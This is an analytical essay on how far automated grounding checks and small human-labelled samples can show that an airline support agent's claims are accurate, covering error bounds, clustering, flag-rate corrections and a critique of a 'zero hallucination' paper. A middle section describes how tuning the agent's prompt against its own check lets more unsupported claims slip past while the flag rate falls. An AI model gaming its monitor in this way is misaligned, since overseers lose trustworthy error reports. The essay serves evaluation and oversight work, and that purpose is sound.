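Suppose the airline's log for March shows that its grounding check passed 9,125 high-impact claims. The log alone is not enough to conclude that the check ran on every claim, that the claims matched their sources, that they were true, or that next month's claims will be true. Each of these conclusions needs more evidence than the one before.

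| Conclusion | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The check ran on every claim | The gateway's own log of delivered messages, to compare with the check's log as in the auditable-claims method |
| The claims matched their sources | People's verdicts on a random sample of claims, including claims that passed |
| The claims were true | Facts from outside the sources, such as the deadline the refunds desk really applies |
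| Future claims will be true | Signs that the model, sources, check and customers' questions haven't changed, and new samples when they do |

### Ten thousand claims

The gap between matching a source and being true is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. The agent drafts 10,000 high-impact claims, and 500 of them have no support in the approved sources. The check catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (The detector in the repair study did slightly worse on both counts.)

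| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,125 claims that pass the check, 100 (1.1%) are unsupported. The 875 that fail go to reviewers at the refunds desk, and of these, 475 are false alarms and 400 are unsupported. If the reviewers miss 30% of the unsupported claims, which would be a good result by the standards of the reviewer experiments, they release another 120, more than the check let through. Assuming they also release all the false alarms, customers receive 9,720 claims, of which 220 are unsupported.

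Supported claims can also be false. If the source is wrong or misapplied for 2% of the 9,025 supported claims that passed, about 180 more false claims reach customers. That is more than the check missed, and a better check wouldn't stop them because they match their sources.

The residual error rate depends on how many of the unsupported claims are also false. If all 220 are true, about 190 false claims remain, consisting of the 180 and 2% of the false alarms that the desk released. That is 2.0% of the claims customers receive. If all 220 are false, the total is about 410, or 4.2%. In either case, quoting the 1.1% as the agent's error rate would be too optimistic.

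In this example, raising the check's catch rate from 80% to 90% would keep only 35 more unsupported claims from customers, because the check would catch 50 more but reviewers would let 15 of those through. Halving the share of source errors would remove about 95 falsehoods. An airline with a weaker check or a better-maintained policy might gain more from improving the check, so it has to measure both.

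### What a clean test can show

Now suppose a tester puts n questions to the agent, verifies every answer and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. The rule works for n above 30.

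| Independent trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single error in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Models often pass small tests by luck. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would pass a 520-prompt test with no harmful responses 59% of the time. But the same test is informative about more frequent failures, since a model with a 1% failure rate would pass only 0.5% of the time. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider such tests nearly worthless, and argues that testers should state which failure rates their sample can rule out.

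The number of trials should also depend on how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. The regulator would need 9,204 clean trials before accepting the lower rate.

All these figures hold only if the tester would recognise every error. If the tester's method catches only 80% of errors, 3,000 clean trials limit the true error rate to about 0.125%. If it catches only 20% of missing conditions, the limit for that type of error is 0.5%. Kaur recommends measuring the method's detection rate with a positive control, a system already known to have the fault. The airline can use drafts with planted errors as its control.

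The test questions must also resemble what customers ask. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Without reason to think the test questions resemble real ones, an agent that makes no errors on the test could still make any number of errors in use. The airline avoids much of this problem by drawing its test questions at random from customers' messages.

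### Claims that fail together

Three thousand claims from one agent are rarely independent trials. If the agent opens the wrong booking at the start of a conversation, it may get the deadline, fee and refund amount all wrong, while opening the right one will probably make all three correct. Later answers also build on earlier ones, so a mistake in the first reply can be repeated in the fifth.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which shrinks the sample to the number of independent trials that would give the same precision:

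effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of claims per conversation and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. With 3,000 claims in 300 conversations and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample is about 1,580. If the checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.19%, compared with 0.1% if the claims were independent. If the claims in each conversation were either all right or all wrong, ρ would be 1 and the bound would rise to 1%. Kaur notes that putting the effective n into the 3/n rule gives a rough approximation, and recommends modeling the clustering to get exact intervals.

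The effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people grounded models mention in their answers, using the raw number of outputs overstated the precision more than fivefold.

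Errors in separate conversations can also share a cause. If the agent misreads the policy's voucher clause, everyone who asks about vouchers gets the same wrong answer. A test with 3,000 customers who ask only 20 different questions may reveal little more than a test with 20 questions. The airline should therefore report how many rules its sample covers as well as how many claims it includes.

A report of check results should also state what it counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. Readers can work out the share of prompts that caused trouble but not the share of responses that were bad, which they would need to estimate how often users get a bad response.

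### Correcting the flag rate

People can't verify every claim, so most organisations will watch the check's flag rate. In the example it is 8.75%, although only 5% of the drafted claims are unsupported. Epidemiologists face the same problem when an imperfect test estimates how common a disease is, and they solve it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The flag rate has two parts:

flag rate = catch rate × u + false alarm rate × (1 − u)

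where u is the share of claims that are unsupported. Solving for u gives

u = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

and for the airline (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to judge models. They estimate the judge's two error rates from human-labelled answers, then compute a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of right ones, intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

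The false alarm rate matters most when unsupported claims are rare. If the airline's check flags 7% of supported claims but the airline assumes 5%, it will observe a flag rate of 10.65% and estimate that 7.5% of claims are unsupported, when the true share is 5%. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to audit recommendations of items that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

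The interval also has to reflect clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether reviewers of the same scientific paper had made similar points. It accounted for clustering by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single comments. The airline can resample whole conversations in the same way.

### Stretching a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference also combines many automatic labels with a few human ones, but it doesn't require separate estimates of the check's error rates. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), it is

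estimate = λ × (flag rate among unlabelled claims) + average of (human label − λ × check label) among labelled claims

A label is 1 for an unsupported claim and 0 for a supported one, and λ sets how much weight the check gets. The second term removes any bias the check introduces, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ.

Suppose people label 400 random claims and find that 20 are unsupported. The check missed 4 of these and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 380. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8.75% + (4 − 19)/400 = 8.75% − 3.75% = 5%.

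All the methods give 5% in this idealized example, but their precision differs. The table shows approximate 95% margins, calculated from the same 400 labels and 10,000 automatic verdicts.

| Method | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ± 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.45 | ± 1.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 3.1 |

With a well-chosen λ, the 10,000 automatic verdicts are worth about 190 extra human labels. Setting λ = 1 makes the estimate less precise than if the verdicts were ignored, because the check's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++, a refined version, chooses λ from the data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues report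 that none of seven judge models was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbots, for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. A small GPT model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when labels are old. Suppose the share of unsupported claims doubles to 10% in April while the check's error rates stay the same. The flag rate rises to 12.5%, and Rogan–Gladen returns the correct 10%. Prediction-powered inference with March's labels gives 8.75% at λ = 1 and only 6.7% at λ = 0.45, because it still relies on March's average. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels from April, and they have to come from a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label.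 An airline that labels only the cases escalated to the refunds desk violates this assumption.

Sometimes the airline needs a yes-or-no answer, for instance whether fewer than 6% of drafted claims are unsupported. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. It converts the 6% limit into the corresponding flag rate, here 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 9.5%, and subtracts a safety margin for chance and for uncertainty about the check. If the airline knew the check's error rates exactly, the flag rate would have to be below 9.0%, and an agent with a rate of 8.75% would pass. If it had estimated them from 2,000 random claims, 100 of them unsupported, the cut-off would be 8.5% and the same agent would fail. The airline could then show only that fewer than 7% of the agent's claims are unsupported. In every practical method that Feng and colleagues tested, not knowing the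 check's error rates made it harder to show that a system met its limit.

Neither correction shows whether a claim is true, because the labels record only whether the policy supports it. To estimate how many of the passed claims are false, people have to check a random sample of them against evidence other than the policy. The check's verdicts can't reduce that work, because every claim in the sample passed.

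### How the evidence goes out of date

A test run in March covers the agent, sources and check that the airline used then. If the airline's policy changes, correct answers can become false, and a new model can make different mistakes. Even if the check stays the same, its error rates may change, because some models' errors are harder to recognise.

Fiedler shows how badly this can mislead. Two judge models graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler applied a Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates, Gemma came out 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its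 lead at about 14 points. These judges were unusually poor at grading Gemma, so an airline with a better check would expect smaller distortions, but it would still need new labels after changing its model.

Optimising an agent against its own check can do similar damage even if the model stays the same. Suppose the check catches 95% of invented amounts but only 20% of missing conditions. If the 500 unsupported claims are 400 invented amounts and 100 missing conditions, the check catches 380 + 20 = 400 of them, which is the 80% in the example. The developers then try many prompts and keep the one with the lowest flag rate. That prompt produces shorter answers, with 100 invented amounts and 400 missing conditions, so the check now catches only 95 + 80 = 175 of the 500 unsupported claims, or 35%.

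| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 500 | 500 |
| Caught by the check | 400 | 175 |
| Missed by the check | 100 | 325 |
| Flag rate | 8.75% | 6.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate with the old error rates | 5% | 2% |

The dashboard shows that unsupported claims have fallen by more than half, but the true number hasn't changed and the check now misses three times as many as before. This can happen without the developers intending it, just from choosing prompts by their flag rate. To guard against it, the airline can have people label new samples that the developers don't use for tuning, or keep a second check that the developers never see. Kaur similarly recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access.

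Who pays for a test also matters. Suppose a developer commissions five tests of 1,000 questions each for an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 answers. Each test has a 37% chance of finding no errors, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five will find none. If the developer publishes only an error-free test, the report may mislead readers even though every number in it is accurate. Kaur recommends that testers publish their sampling plan and decision criteria before a deployment decision, which makes this kind of selection visible. Kaur also considers independent evaluation necessary, because better methods don't remove the conflict of interest. Frequent tests, such as the quarterly ones under AIUC-1, keep the evidence recent but don't ensure that the tester is independent.

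### A claim of zero hallucination

The boldest claim about what checks can achieve comes from a vendor, FlowX.AI. In July 2026, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at the company published *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, which describes HALO, a system with six layers: answers from approved content, a fixed workflow around the model, verification by a judge and by matching against the source, abstention, full logging, and continuous monitoring.

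The paper has "zero" in its title but defines zero hallucination as a commitment to make failures "observable, bounded, and actionable", and its limitations section says that some will escape. But its conclusion says a hallucination can't reach the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". These statements can't both be right, because a hallucination that every layer misses reaches the user unseen and unflagged.

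The paper argues that the escape rate is the product of the layers' individual miss rates. That is true only if the layers' errors are independent and each layer examines every claim and can block it. In the airline example, the check misses 20% of unsupported claims and the reviewers miss 30%, so multiplying the rates gives 6%. But the reviewers see only the claims that the check flags. Of 500 unsupported claims, the check misses 100 and the reviewers miss 120 of the 400 it flags, so 220, or 44%, escape. Logging and monitoring don't block the first bad answer.

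The researchers tested two of the six layers in a separate version of the software that they built for the experiments, using the 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth. The source-matching method caught 84.2% of the answers with a hallucination, and 41.5% of its flags were correct. Those rates imply that it passed about 790 answers, of which about 150 (19%) contained a hallucination. It also flagged roughly 1,120 of the 1,757 answers without hallucinations.

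Răduță and colleagues describe the method as strong on text written from structured records, where its F1 was 0.776. Judging from the paper's figures, about 580 of the 900 answers in that group contained a hallucination. Flagging all 900 would have given an F1 of about 0.78, so the method's score is no evidence that it can detect hallucinations. The AUROC of 0.667 is a better measure, and it shows a modest ability to tell answers with hallucinations from those without.

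The judge models did much better, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging either judge's score with the matching score made the result slightly worse. The paper gives no miss rate for the judges at any threshold, so readers can't calculate from it how many hallucinations the two layers together would let through.

The paper's other numbers come from an invented insurer. In monitoring, its agent hallucinates in 28% of cases, against a limit of 20%, and is correct in 72%, against a target of 90%. The system tries several fixes on 50 test cases and adopts one that cuts hallucinations to 8% and raises accuracy to 88%, still below the 90% target. The system scores candidate fixes on the same nine measures it later monitors, so it risks tuning the agent to its own checker. Using test cases with known correct answers and then running a trial on live traffic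 reduces this risk, but the live trial uses the same scoring.

The layered design is sensible, and the admission that averaging didn't help makes the paper more credible than most marketing. The data show that a judge can rank answers in an old public test set fairly well by whether their sources support them. But the data don't show how often false claims reach users, so they can't support "zero" as a buyer would understand it from the title.

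### Check results in an assurance argument

An assurance argument, or safety case, breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and states the evidence for each. The airline might start with the claim that at most 5% of the high-impact claims its agent sent to customers in March were false.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The records cover every message | The gateway's log and the check's log match | A delivered message that the check's log doesn't contain |
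| The sample represents what customers received | Software drew 1,000 released claims at random, one per conversation | The agent's developers chose the conversations |
| The labels are right | Two members of staff verified each claim outside the source, without seeing the check's verdict | Staff compared the claims only with version 7 |
| The error rate is below 5% | 31 of the 1,000 claims were false, with a 95% upper bound of about 4.2% | Most of the claims concerned the same few rules |

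The sample gives a direct estimate of 3.1%, which fits the earlier calculation if about half of the unsupported claims were also false. Staff shouldn't see the check's verdict because it may influence their own. The audit of catalogue recommendations acknowledges this weakness in its labelling form, which displayed the judge's answer.

The 9,125 passes help with only the first row, as a record that the check examined the messages. They would be more useful for estimating how many claims are supported, where they can make an estimate from a small human-labeled sample more precise. They also help between samples, because a sudden change in the flag rate is a reason for the airline to label more claims.

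An argument of this kind should show how strong each piece of evidence is. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates an agent's safeguards from 0 to 3 and separately records whether the evidence is documentation, code, behaviour in actual runs or an independent test. Fixed rules then give each agent a level from 0 to 7 stripes. The researchers rated 30 public agents using only code and documentation, which can earn at most two stripes. Seventeen agents got one stripe, one got two, and 12 remained undecided because the judge models hadn't seen the necessary files. The levels also depended on which evidence the judge models saw. A second rating matched the first in 27 of 30 cases with the same evidence, but in only 11 of 22 with different evidence. The researchers haven't yet validated the levels, so the evidence grades are more useful to the airline than the levels are. A document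 that describes the grounding check would get a low grade. The sample of 1,000 claims would get a higher one, but not the highest, because the airline's own staff labelled it.

Few developers publish enough detail for a reader to grade their evidence. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur's reporting template includes both, along with the unit of counting, the degree of clustering, the upper bound, and the strongest claim the design supports.

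The airline needs further evidence to reuse the March figure for April. It can report that the model, prompts, policy and check are the same versions, that the flag rate is still close to 8.75%, and that the check still catches about 80% of planted errors. If version 8 of the policy takes effect on 10 April, the March sample supports a claim about at most the first nine days, and the airline has no measured error rate for the rest of the month until staff verify a new sample.
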